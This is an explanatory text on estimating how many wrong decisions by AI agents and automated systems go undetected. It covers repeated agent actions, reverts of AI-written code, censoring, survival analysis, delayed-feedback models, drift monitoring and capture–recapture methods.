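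A simple way to look for such harm is to search for repeated calls. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that flagged an episode when the agent's first block after the failure called a function that had already succeeded in an earlier step and that created or added something. They applied it to all 195 episodes in which they could determine whether the agent had done harm, including those where the databases had not confirmed a partly completed block. The agent had done harm in 51 of the 195. The rule's precision was 0.91, but it found only 41% of the harmful continuations. The published rates imply the following counts.

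| Kind of harm | Harmful continuations | Rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated action | 28 | 21 |
| Deletion or wrong first action | 23 | 0 |
| All | 51 | 21 |

The rule can't detect a deletion or a wrong first order because neither involves repetition. Among the 2025 and 2026 models, repeated actions made up only a quarter of the harmful continuations, and the rule found 15% of the total.

Searching for later repairs would have worked even less well. It would have found at most two of the 51 harmful continuations, because in the other 49 the damage was still there at the end of the run. The simulation has no accounts team, and no customer to complain about an unwanted delivery, so this result covers only repairs that the agent made itself before its run ended.

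Systems usually guard against repeated actions by giving each action an identifier and ignoring a second request with the same one. In a small trial with 17 episodes, this did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the repeated action a new identifier. The researchers calculated that comparing the content of requests instead would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 confirmed cases, depending on how strict the comparison was, but in none of the six with a wrong first action. It would also have treated as repeats about 250 actions that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had emptied. Two identical refunds can also both be correct, for example if a customer lost two $40 parcels.

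The study has limits besides the simulation. Nearly all the confirmed episodes (136 of 145) involved the shopping app. Of the 100 newer episodes, 86 came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and the 15% figure appears to be based on only about 20 harmful continuations. The study is therefore weak evidence about newer models in general.

The database copies also left out some tables. The researchers at first labeled seven episodes harmless because the copies showed no change, but the agents had written to the missing tables. A company could make the same mistake by searching for corrections in only some of its records.

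### Reverted code

Software projects save each change to their code as a *commit*, and this detailed history makes later repairs easier to study. A coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Cognition's Devin submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, which the project *merges* if it accepts them.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment, so some of these changes may not have gone unreviewed.

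The clearest correction is a *revert*, a commit that undoes an earlier one. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts within 90 days of a merge. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for human developers and 14.5% for Devin. Three other agents had rates between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate for the study to establish a difference.

These figures don't show that Codex makes half as many errors as people. The human pull requests all came from projects that also used agents, but many of the agents' requests came from other projects, where developers may revert code more or less readily. People may also give agents easier tasks.

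Kraishan's method may also have counted reverts of unrelated work, because it searched for revert messages among all later commits to the file that a pull request had changed most. That might help explain why the human rate was so high. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) counted a commit only if a later message named it as reverted, and found a rate of 2.81% for hand-written changes to the Linux kernel, though Linux may just have fewer reverts. Both methods miss cases in which a developer rewrites the code without calling the change a revert.

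A project may revert code that isn't faulty, for example after a policy decision or a dispute about formatting. *ReDef* (2025) used an AI model to check 6,257 reverted changes before treating them as examples of defects, and kept 3,164. It discarded the others mostly because developers had not given a clear reason for the revert. If the model judged the retained cases correctly, at least half of the reverts undid real faults. The true share could be much higher, because many of the unexplained reverts may also have done so.

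### Tracing a bug fix to its origin

Developers often repair a fault with a new commit instead of a revert, and they may not note which earlier change caused it. The *SZZ* method tries to find that change. Its name comes from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, describe how it works:

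1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, using its message or a link to a bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. Look up the commit that last changed each of those lines.
4. Ignore commits made after the bug report, and treat the rest as possible causes.

Suppose an agent writes code that gives free shipping on orders over $50, when the offer should include orders of exactly $50. A developer later corrects the line, and SZZ traces the error to the agent's commit. But if a colleague had changed the line's spacing before the fix, basic SZZ would trace the error to the colleague's commit. If the agent had forgotten to check for an empty cart, the fix might only add lines, so SZZ would have no changed or deleted line to trace.

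The cause of a bug can also be in a different file from the fix, as when a developer renames a function but forgets to update the code that uses it. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the Linux kernel in which more than 13% of the commits that caused a bug shared no file with the fix.

Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested the original method on four sets of bugs with known causes. On average, 41–49% of the commits it flagged were real causes, and it found 58–68% of the real causes. The corresponding figures for an AI agent they built were 65–78% and 56–76%, so the agent's main advantage was that it wrongly flagged fewer commits.

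The recorded causes of bugs can be wrong too. Kondo and colleagues let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search project histories in its own way for the causes of 79 bugs. They compared its findings with reference answers drawn from developers' own statements about what caused each bug. It scored 0.771 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its answers that were correct with the share of causes it found, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The score rose to 0.938 after the researchers corrected mistakes and ambiguities in the reference answers.

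### Comparing AI-written code with human code

Studies have also compared AI-written and human code using measures other than reverts. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that fixed a merged one. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines in 182 projects and also classified the reason for each change.

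| Signal | Study | AI-written | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fix within 30 days of a merge | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Line changed or deleted by the end of 2025 | Rahman and colleagues | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Line changed by a bug fix within 180 days | Xia and Miller | 4.0% | 2.7% |

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a program to find fixes that followed an agent's pull request within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. It found such fixes for 22.9% of 4,505 pull requests. People and an AI judge then read the pull requests alongside the fixes and confirmed a direct repair for only 4.5% of the 4,505. Counting every later fix to the same files as a repair would have given a rate about five times too high. The 3.7% in the table covers the shorter period for which human data were also available.

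Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. That could mean agents make more errors, or that more of their errors get repaired quickly. Of the confirmed fixes to agents' work, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the original code. The rates in the table would also fit equal error rates, for example if 6% of changes were faulty in both groups and 61% of agents' faults but 39% of people's led to a fix within 30 days.

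Rahman and colleagues found that, when each pull request is weighted equally, AI-written lines were 17% less likely to change at any given time than human-written lines in the same project. When each line is weighted equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominate and the difference is no longer statistically significant. The researchers treat a change as neither good nor bad, because developers also edit sound code to add features.

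Xia and Miller found no clear difference in how often AI-written and human-written lines changed overall, but AI-written lines received bug fixes and other corrective changes at a 49% higher rate (95% interval 5% to 112%). AI-written code also needed about 6% more maintenance, relative to human code, for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests a project merged without review. This association doesn't show that reviews would have prevented the extra work.

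The result for corrective changes depends on how researchers identify bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated a version of Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. AI-written code had a 32% lower rate of corrective changes than human code when keyword rules classified the changes first, and a 37% higher rate when AI models classified them, but neither difference was statistically significant.

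The keyword rules were less reliable than the AI models. They often labeled a change as a bug fix because its message contained the word "fix", even if the change only tidied the code. The AI models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. It is still unclear whether AI-written code needs more bug fixes than human code.

### Changed plans and unused code

In the same re-analysis, after correcting for classification errors, only about one in four commits that changed earlier code fixed a defect. This was true of both AI-written and human-written code. Treating every change as a sign of error would therefore be wrong in most cases.

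Suppose an agent writes correct code for shipping to France, and the shop then stops selling there. A developer deletes the code, and all its lines count as short-lived in a survival study. If the code had charged the wrong tax, the deletion would have removed the fault without anyone recording a fix.

Faulty code that nobody runs can survive much longer. Suppose a project merges code in December 2026 that crashes whenever an order arrives on February 29. The next February 29 is in 2028, so customers will have no crash to report for more than a year. Unless someone happens to read or test the code, it would outlast the observation window of every study in the table and count as a success, even though it was faulty from the start.

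Even faults that a program can detect may remain in the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 22.7% of the problems that automatic code checkers found in agents' work were still present in the latest version of the project. Some of these warnings may have been false alarms, and developers may have judged others too minor to fix. Counting only reverts and bug fixes would miss any real faults that remained.

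## Signals that arrive late or are never counted

A wrong decision that has produced no signal so far may still produce one later, as with code that crashes only on February 29. The signal may also arrive after the organization has stopped counting, or never arrive at all.

Suppose a system makes 100 wrong decisions on the same day, and 60 of them eventually lead to a complaint. The other 40 never do, perhaps because the people affected don't notice the error or don't think an objection is worth the trouble. Of the 60 complaints, 40% arrive within 7 days, 70% within 30 days and 90% within 90 days.

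| Days since the decisions | Complaints so far | Complaints still to come | Errors that never lead to a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24 | 36 | 40 |
| 30 | 42 | 18 | 40 |
| 90 | 54 | 6 | 40 |

If the company stops counting after 90 days, it misses the last 6 complaints. Statisticians call this *censoring*, which means that observation of a case ends before its signal could appear. A longer observation window would recover those 6 complaints but none of the 40 silent errors. Sensitivity therefore rises with the length of the window, from 24% after a week to 54% after 90 days, but it can't exceed 60%.

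### How delay distorts comparisons

Suppose an old and a new system each make 2,000 decisions and get 100 wrong, with the delays in the table and no false alarms. The company has tracked the old system's decisions for 90 days and received 54 complaints (2.7%). It has tracked the new system's decisions for only a week and received 24 (1.2%), so the new system appears to have less than half the error rate. Even with 200 errors, the new system would have drawn only 48 complaints by then and would still look better.

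Growth can similarly make the complaint rate misleadingly low. Suppose a system decides 2,000 cases on the first day of every month and gets 5% of them wrong. Each batch leads to 42 complaints in its first month and 6 in each of the next three, so the company receives 60 complaints a month, or 3% of that month's decisions. If the volume doubles to 4,000 for one month, complaints rise only to 102, because 18 of them come from the smaller, older batches, and the rate drops to 2.6%. When the volume returns to 2,000 the next month, the company receives 66 complaints and the rate rises to 3.3%, although the system's error rate has stayed at 5% throughout.

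In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) measured how large such distortions can be for US mortgages. They trained models using only the defaults that had happened by a given date, and counted every other loan as good. For the six most recent years of loans, the models' predicted seven-year default rates were too low, with a median error of 59% to 66%.

More data can make this worse. Some monitoring programs compare recent cases with older ones and discard the older ones if they seem to differ. Recent cases always have fewer recorded outcomes, so with enough data such a program will find a difference even if nothing has changed, and will keep only the newest cases, whose records are the least complete. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, the error of one such method rose to 80% as the data grew, while a version that accounted for the age of the cases ended at 1%.

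Delay can also make a good detection system look bad. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a payment-fraud case in which the number of confirmed fraudsters leveled off while a system kept flagging accounts. Anyone who calculated precision at that point would have counted many of the new flags as false alarms. But the platform eventually banned many accounts that were not on the police's list, often under later fraud cases.

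### Comparing decisions of the same age

The simplest remedy is to group decisions by the period in which they were made and compare these groups, called *cohorts*, at the same age. In the example with two systems, the company would count only complaints made within seven days of each decision. It would find 24 for each system, or 24 for the old one and 48 for the new one if the new one made twice as many errors. This ignores 30 of the complaints about the old system, but the comparison is fair as long as customers of both systems take equally long to complain.

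An early gap between cohorts may not last. At T-Tech, the AI agent's advantage over the scripted bot in repeat contacts was smaller after five days than after 48 hours. A company should therefore compare cohorts at several ages and check whether a gap at seven days is still there at 30.

### Scaling up from past delays

Comparing cohorts at the same age shows which system draws more early complaints, but a company may also want to estimate how many complaints a recent cohort will eventually draw. Insurers make a similar estimate when they set aside money for accidents that policyholders have not reported yet. In the *chain-ladder method*, they calculate how much older cohorts' claims grew from one age to the next and assume that recent cohorts' claims will grow by the same factors.

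| Age of the cohort | Complaints so far | Growth to the next age | Growth to the final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 24 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 30 days | 42 | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| 90 days | 54 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Since 40% of complaints usually arrive within a week, a new cohort with 24 complaints after a week should end up with 24 × 2.5 = 60. This estimate misses the 40 errors that never lead to a complaint, because the factor of 2.5 is calculated only from complaints that did arrive. To estimate all 100 errors, the company would have to know that only 60% of errors lead to a complaint, and it could learn that only by having people review decisions.

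Scaling up also magnifies chance variation. A week with 18 or 30 complaints instead of 24 would be quite ordinary, but the estimated total would then be 45 or 75.

An organization can measure delays only for signals that have already arrived, so its past figures can make delays look shorter than they are. A company that looked at the cohort on day 90 would find that 42 of the 54 complaints received so far, or 78%, had come within 30 days, but the share of the final 60 is 70%. Published delay figures can have the same limitation. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) reports how quickly fraud labels arrived for payments made in April and May 2026, but counts only labels that had arrived by late October.

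The chain ladder fails when people start to complain sooner or later than before. If a new feedback button raises the share of complaints that arrive in the first week from 40% to 60%, the same 100 errors still lead to 60 complaints in total, but 36 of them arrive in the first week. The old factor of 2.5 turns these into an estimate of 90. The estimate can also rise when the true rate falls. Yin and colleagues calculate an example in which outcomes arrive 30% faster than usual and the final rate is 10% lower. After two years of a seven-year period, the chain ladder puts the final rate 7% above the usual one.

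In their data on US patent applications, the chain ladder likewise predicted too few grants for years in which examiners worked slowly and too many once they had sped up. A young cohort contains little information about its own speed. In the same calculated setting, an analyst who had to estimate that speed would need 58 times as much data to match the precision of an estimate made with a known speed. Estimating a separate speed for each cohort brought no significant improvement in any of the four data sets that Yin and colleagues studied.

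Yin and colleagues tested the correction for age on records of 1.4 million small-business loans and 3.9 million US federal civil cases, and published their plan before downloading the data. Compared with treating every pending case as a negative, the correction reduced the error in models' predicted rates by 73% for the loans and 91% for the civil cases. That is a weak baseline, and the outcomes were loan losses and settlements, not wrong decisions. The method also worked poorly when conditions changed suddenly. For mortgages in the housing crisis of 2006–2012, the chain ladder's estimates had a median error of 59%, not much better than the 68% for raw counts.

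### Survival curves

Survival analysis does not require sorting cases into cohorts, because it uses each case for as long as someone has observed it. Medical researchers developed it for studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. In a study of complaints, a case "survives" a period if nobody complains about it during that time.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions lead to a complaint in the first week. Another 480 are only a week old, so their record ends there. Of the remaining 500, 10 lead to a complaint over the next three weeks. A simple count gives 30 complaints from 1,000 decisions, or 3%. The *Kaplan–Meier method* instead calculates the chance of getting through each period without a complaint, which is 98% in the first week (980 out of 1,000) and 98% in the next three (490 out of 500). Multiplying the two gives 96%, so about 4% of decisions lead to a complaint within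 four weeks.

The calculation assumes that the 480 recent decisions will eventually draw complaints at the same rate as the older ones. This is reasonable if the two groups differ only in date, but not if a new version of the software made the recent ones or if their records ended for a reason connected with the error.

### When a signal is no longer possible

Sometimes another event makes the signal impossible, such as a customer closing an account. Statisticians call this a *competing event*.

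Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers complain in the first month and 400 others close their accounts at the end of that month. In the second month, 50 of the remaining 500 complain. The company has then received complaints from 150 customers, or 15%, and can use that figure to plan how many staff it needs to handle complaints. The Kaplan–Meier method, if it treats the closed accounts as ordinary censoring, gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. This estimates the share of customers who would have complained if everyone had stayed, but only if those who left were no more likely to complain than those who remained.

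That assumption is doubtful if some customers left because of a wrong decision. In the extreme case, where all 400 would have complained, the figure would be 55%. The company can't test the assumption with complaint records, but it could review a sample of decisions about customers who left.

When the deadline for appeals passes, signals from everyone stop at once. If people have 30 days to appeal, the total number of appeals stops rising after day 30, even though some people may not discover the mistake until later. An analyst who sees the total level off might conclude that appeals had caught all the errors they were ever going to catch.

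Modeling the competing event can also improve predictions. Abandoning a patent application, for example, rules out a grant. Yin and colleagues found that a standard model with separate rates for grants and abandonments had a median error of 7.5%, compared with 26% for the chain ladder, although the model with separate rates also used information such as the backlog of applications.

### Exonerations from death row

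*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) used survival analysis to estimate a hidden error rate in human decisions. The signal was exoneration, an official finding that a convicted person is no longer legally responsible for the crime. Exoneration can take many years. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that the 3,797 exonerated people in a US registry had spent an average of more than nine years in prison.

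American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) won exoneration through proceedings that began by the end of 2004. That share underestimates the rate of wrongful convictions, partly because many of the others had arrived on death row only recently. Courts and governors had also moved more than a third of the 7,482 off death row, mostly to life sentences. Lawyers and judges pay much less attention to prisoners who no longer face execution, and Gross and colleagues estimated that the exoneration rate for them falls to about one eighth of what it was.

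The researchers therefore estimated what share of people sentenced to death would have been exonerated if all of them had remained under threat of execution. They counted only the 107 exonerations that had begun under that threat, and treated removal from death row as censoring. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, they estimated the share at 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 5.2%.

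The method requires that people who left death row and people who stayed were equally likely to be exonerated. Gross and colleagues doubted this. They thought executed prisoners were less likely to be innocent, because lawyers and courts search hardest for mistakes as an execution approaches. They also thought prisoners with reduced sentences were more likely to be innocent, because doubts about guilt can persuade a court or governor to spare someone's life.

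To test how much this mattered, they treated execution and resentencing as competing events. A person sentenced to death had a 2.2% chance of exoneration under threat of execution within 21.4 years, a 24% chance of execution and a 48% chance of a reduced sentence. The overall estimate depends on how many of the executed or resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated if they had stayed on death row. The table assumes that none of the executed prisoners would have been.

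| Assumed chance for people with reduced sentences | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Same as the average (2.2%) | 3.3% |
| 1.77 times the average | 4.1% |
| Twice the average | 4.4% |

Gross and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume twice the average chance, and they called their 4.1% estimate conservative. But their support for that assumption is mostly anecdotal, and using the average chance would lower the estimate by a fifth.

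Exoneration is also an imperfect sign of innocence. If 10% of the exonerated people were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. But the calculation also assumes that every innocent person who spends 21.4 years under threat of execution will eventually be exonerated. If some are not, the true rate of wrongful conviction would be higher.

That assumption lets Gross and colleagues treat a signal rate as an estimate of the error rate. It is plausible only because nearly every prisoner on death row has a lawyer and courts review almost every case repeatedly. Nobody scrutinizes a refused $40 refund that closely, so a survival curve for complaints would normally level off well below the error rate.

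### Models in which some cases never signal

Medical statisticians also use survival models for diseases that never return in some patients. These *cure models* separately estimate how many patients will ever relapse and how long those patients take to relapse.

share signalled so far = share that will ever signal × share of those signals that have arrived

The two parts are hard to separate early on. The 24 complaints after a week could be 40% of an eventual 60, 80% of an eventual 30 or 25% of an eventual 96. Their timing within the week gives some clue, but the answer becomes clear only when new complaints have nearly stopped. Yin and colleagues cite a 1987 warning that such estimates are imprecise until about 80% of the eventual events have happened. In the 100-error example, that would be some time between day 30 and day 90.

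Even a perfect estimate would not give the error rate. If the 100 errors were among 2,000 decisions, the model would estimate that 60 decisions eventually lead to a complaint and 1,940 never do. Those 1,940 include 1,900 right decisions and 40 wrong ones, and the timing of the 60 complaints can't show which are which.

### Chapelle's model and its successors

The machine-learning version of this idea comes from online advertising. Advertisers want to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase, but some purchases happen up to a month later. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Chapelle (2014) proposed combining one model that predicts whether a purchase will ever happen with another that predicts how long it will take. The absence of a purchase is almost no evidence at first, but after a long wait it becomes good evidence that none will come.

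Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential curve, so a purchase that has not happened yet is equally likely to come on any given day. If *p* is the chance that a purchase ever happens, *d* the average delay and *t* the time since the click, then

chance of a purchase still to come = p × e^(−t/d) ÷ (1 − p + p × e^(−t/d))

If a click has a 20% chance of leading to a purchase and the average delay is 10 days, a click with no purchase after one day still has an 18% chance of leading to one. The chance falls to 8% after 10 days and 1% after 30. A model that counted every click without a purchase as a failure would therefore be wrong about many recent clicks and very few old ones.

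Yin and colleagues tested the approach on mortgages, with default in place of purchase. The median error of the predicted default rates was 38% in the crisis years and 23% in 2013–2018, compared with 66% and 59% when they counted only the defaults that had already happened. Correcting the same kind of model with chain-ladder estimates gave median errors of 49% and 26%.

Later researchers relaxed some of Chapelle's assumptions. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) dropped the exponential curve. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) reweighted training cases to account for purchases that had not happened yet. Other methods wait briefly, use the outcomes known by then, and correct the model when late purchases arrive. But *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions*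 (2023) points out that many of these methods assume delays stay the same, a weakness they share with the chain ladder.

*Display advertising* (2017) explains that Chapelle's model also assumes a purchase is final. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied purchases that customers later return for a refund. They found it better to predict the purchase and the refund separately than to directly predict a purchase that won't be refunded. Error signals can also have two stages, as when a customer disputes a payment and the merchant then wins the dispute.

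In advertising, Chapelle's model correctly records no purchase when none ever follows a click, but a wrong refusal is still an error even if nobody ever complains about it. A company that trained the model on complaints would get good predictions of complaints, and could easily mistake them for predictions of errors.

How much an analyst can learn from a long silence also depends on what causes the delay. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, analyzes a setting in which the true answer becomes known for some cases before a deadline. Silence carries no information if right and wrong decisions take equally long to resolve. If every wrong decision comes to light by the deadline, silence proves that a decision was right. Silence can also leave an analyst less certain. Suppose 90 of 100 refusals are wrong and an agency quickly reverses 80 of those 90. Any given refusal initially had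 a 90% chance of being wrong, but each of the 20 that remain has a 50% chance.

### Watching the inputs during the wait

All these methods need some early signals. Before those arrive, an organization can check whether the incoming data or the system's outputs have changed. Banks have good reason to try this, since fraud disputes can arrive months after the payment.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring on about 590,000 real online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days. Over the next five 30-day periods, three monitors compared the payment data, the model's fraud scores and its confidence with those from the first period, without using fraud labels. Solozobov then altered the data in three ways and checked whether the monitors responded.

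| Simulated change | Periods in which monitoring responded |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three payment details | 5 of 5 |
| Random noise and changed fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Changed fraud labels only | 0 of 5 |

In the last scenario, Solozobov relabeled more and more fraudulent payments as genuine, until only 0.2% of payments counted as fraud. The model's F1 score for detecting fraud fell to 0.008 in the final period, compared with 0.142 without the relabeling, but the monitors' readings were exactly the same. The readings had to match because the monitors used only the payments and the model's outputs, which the relabeling didn't change. In practice, thieves could cause the same problem by making their purchases look like ordinary ones.

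The successes are less impressive than they look because the added noise was strong enough to be obvious, and a change in the data doesn't always cause errors. In the first period with noise, the monitors responded even though the model's F1 score was nearly the same as without it (0.179 compared with 0.178). Such an alarm is a reason to review some decisions, but it can't show how many are wrong.

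Solozobov also calculated how a score for the quality of the available evidence would decline over 30 to 180 days without new fraud labels. After 60 days the score fell to 0.42 with no change in the data, and to 0.24 when the link between payments and fraud changed. Solozobov chose the score's weights and its rate of decline, so these figures illustrate the formula and don't measure how quickly a real bank's evidence goes out of date.

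Solozobov recommends checking true outcomes at regular intervals to catch what the monitors miss. A bank that regularly called a random sample of cardholders, for example, might discover a new kind of fraud months before all the disputes had come in.

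## Estimating the error rate from several imperfect signals

An organization often has several signals about the same decisions. A shop might record repeat contacts, appeals, chargebacks and duplicate refunds found by its accounts team. One signal may reveal an error that another misses, so together they reveal more errors than any one of them alone. Under certain conditions, the organization can also use the overlap between signals to estimate how many errors they all missed.

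### Checking every case with a signal

The simplest way to combine signals is to review every case that has at least one. In the ticket example, the company resolved 10,000 tickets and got 500 wrong. Customers contacted the company again after 40% of the wrong resolutions and 4% of the right ones. Suppose customers can also appeal, and do so after 20% of wrong resolutions and 1% of right ones. The table assumes that the two signals are independent among wrongly resolved tickets and among rightly resolved ones, so within each group, customers who made contact again are as likely to appeal as those who didn't.

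| Tickets sent for review | Errors found | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact | 200 | 380 | 300 |
| Appeal | 100 | 95 | 400 |
| Either signal | 260 | 471 | 240 |
| Both signals | 40 | 4 | 460 |

Adding appeals to repeat contacts finds 60 more errors but also produces 91 more false alarms. Nearly all decisions on tickets with both signals are wrong, but a company that reviewed only those tickets would miss 92% of its errors. A trained model could weigh the signals instead of counting them, like the one that sorted emergency-room records, but it would have no evidence for detecting the 240 errors with no signal.

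Even several signals combined can miss most errors. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared expert reviews of 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals with four reporting systems: informal complaints, formal complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports. The reviewers had found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care rather than by the illness. The four systems together contained 18 of these (3.6%). Of the 348 patients named in a report, only 16 had a matching adverse event, although some of the other reports may have described other kinds of real problems.

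### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch are marked. The same *capture–recapture* method can estimate how many errors two signals both missed.

Suppose a shop's billing program overcharges some customers. Reviewers confirm 120 overcharges among complaints to the shop and 100 among bank disputes, with 40 on both lists, so the shop knows of 180. Customers had complained about 40 of the 100 disputed overcharges, which suggests that they complain about 40% of all overcharges. If the 120 found through complaints are 40% of the total, the total is 300, and 120 overcharges appear on neither list.

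estimated total = errors on first list × errors on second list ÷ errors on both

With lists this short, the 95% interval from chance alone is roughly 240 to 350. Software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect the same document. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* applied it to a French database of reported drug reactions and estimated that the database contained only 6.1% of the kidney injuries that drugs had caused.

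*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* sets out the method's strict requirements for a similar study. Every case must be real, both lists must cover the same population and period, and researchers must match the cases correctly. Cases must be equally likely to be caught, and the two lists must be independent.

Reviewers have to confirm the errors before estimating the total, because false entries inflate it. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the problem in ecology, where a misread DNA sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. If the shop's complaint list also contained 120 complaints about correct charges, none of which matched a dispute, the estimate would double to 600. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If the shop overlooked 10 of the 40 matches because customers used different email addresses, the estimate would rise to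 400.

### When the two lists are not independent

Independence is harder to achieve than clean records. In each row of the table, the true number of overcharges is 300.

| Situation | Complaints | Disputes | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signals | 120 | 100 | 40 | 300 |
| The same customers tend to do both | 120 | 100 | 50 | 240 |
| Refunds prevent some disputes | 120 | 80 | 20 | 480 |

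In the middle row, half of the overcharges affect customers who object readily. Of these customers, 60% complain and 50% lodge a dispute, compared with 20% and about 17% of the others. The two lists therefore overlap more than they would if complaints and disputes were independent, which makes complaints appear to catch a larger share of overcharges than they do. The estimate implies 70 overcharges on neither list, but there are 130. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that this kind of dependence is common in public health and makes estimates too low.

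In the last row, the shop refunds 20 of the 40 customers who would have both complained and lodged a dispute, so those 20 never go to their bank. This halves the overlap and makes the estimate much too high. Signals that catch different kinds of error also inflate the estimate. If customers report overcharges and the accounts team finds duplicate refunds, the two lists will hardly overlap, even if there are few errors.

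Two lists aren't enough to determine which of these situations applies. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) explains that a model that allows for dependence has more unknowns than the lists have counts. The lists also can't account for customers who never object. If another 200 overcharges affected such customers, the lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 300 instead of 500.

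The formula can be checked against the Dutch hospital figures, where reviewers had found 498 adverse events. Staff had reported 10 of them and patients 9, with one event reported by both, so the formula gives a total of only 90. This underestimate doesn't prove that the reports were dependent, because two independent lists of that length would share at least one event about one time in six. If staff and patients had reported no event in common, the formula would have required dividing by zero.

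### A test with a known total

Theodoro (2026) ran a more informative test in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which counts missing records of AI agents' actions. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions and shut down the programs that forwarded the logs, so that real outages destroyed some records. A separate ledger of every action gave the true total.

The log from the program that made each request and the log from the server that received it failed at the same times. A third source, the state of the data at the end of the run, was unaffected by the outages but couldn't show actions that the agent had later undone or overwritten.

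Theodoro planned 300 runs of the main experiment and set aside 23, mostly because of timing faults. In the remaining 277, the 95% interval for a capture–recapture estimate from the two logs contained the true total only 10 times. The estimates averaged 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. When Theodoro combined the two logs into one list and compared it with the final state of the data, the interval contained the true total in 269 runs, which is 90% of the 300 planned even if all 23 excluded runs count as failures.

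The third source, the final state, helped because its gaps were mostly unrelated to the outages. It showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others. In separate simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time but was barely wider, so an analyst would have had no warning.

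Complaints and appeals resemble the two logs, because a customer who doesn't notice an error will appear in neither. A shop would do better to combine them into one list and compare it with a list that doesn't depend on customers, such as the accounts team's findings. Even then, both lists might miss small overcharges, since customers ignore them and accounts teams often check only larger amounts.

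### The Hui–Walter method

Capture–recapture works only if someone confirms the errors. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to avoid this requirement by applying two tests to two groups of people with different rates of disease. In principle, an organization could do the same with two signals and two groups of decisions that have different error rates.

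The method has six unknowns: the sensitivity of each signal, the false-alarm rate of each signal, and the error rate in each group. Every decision is followed by both signals, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four shares in a group must add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent figures, and two groups provide six. That gives six equations for six unknowns, whereas a single group would give three equations for five unknowns. One of the equations for each group is

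share with both signals = error rate × sensitivity 1 × sensitivity 2 + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate 1 × false-alarm rate 2

Suppose the company divides its tickets into simple and complicated ones, with 10,000 of each. It gets 5% of the simple tickets and 20% of the complicated ones wrong, but doesn't know this. With the same rates of repeat contacts and appeals as before, it would see these counts:

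| | Simple tickets | Complicated tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 44 | 163 |
| Repeat contact only | 536 | 957 |
| Appeal only | 151 | 317 |
| Neither | 9,269 | 8,563 |

Solving the equations for these counts gives error rates of about 5% and 20%, without anyone reading a ticket. The equations also have a second solution, with right and wrong decisions swapped, but the company can rule it out if it knows that the signals are more common after errors. The method requires the two groups to have different error rates, and the estimates become imprecise if the rates are close.

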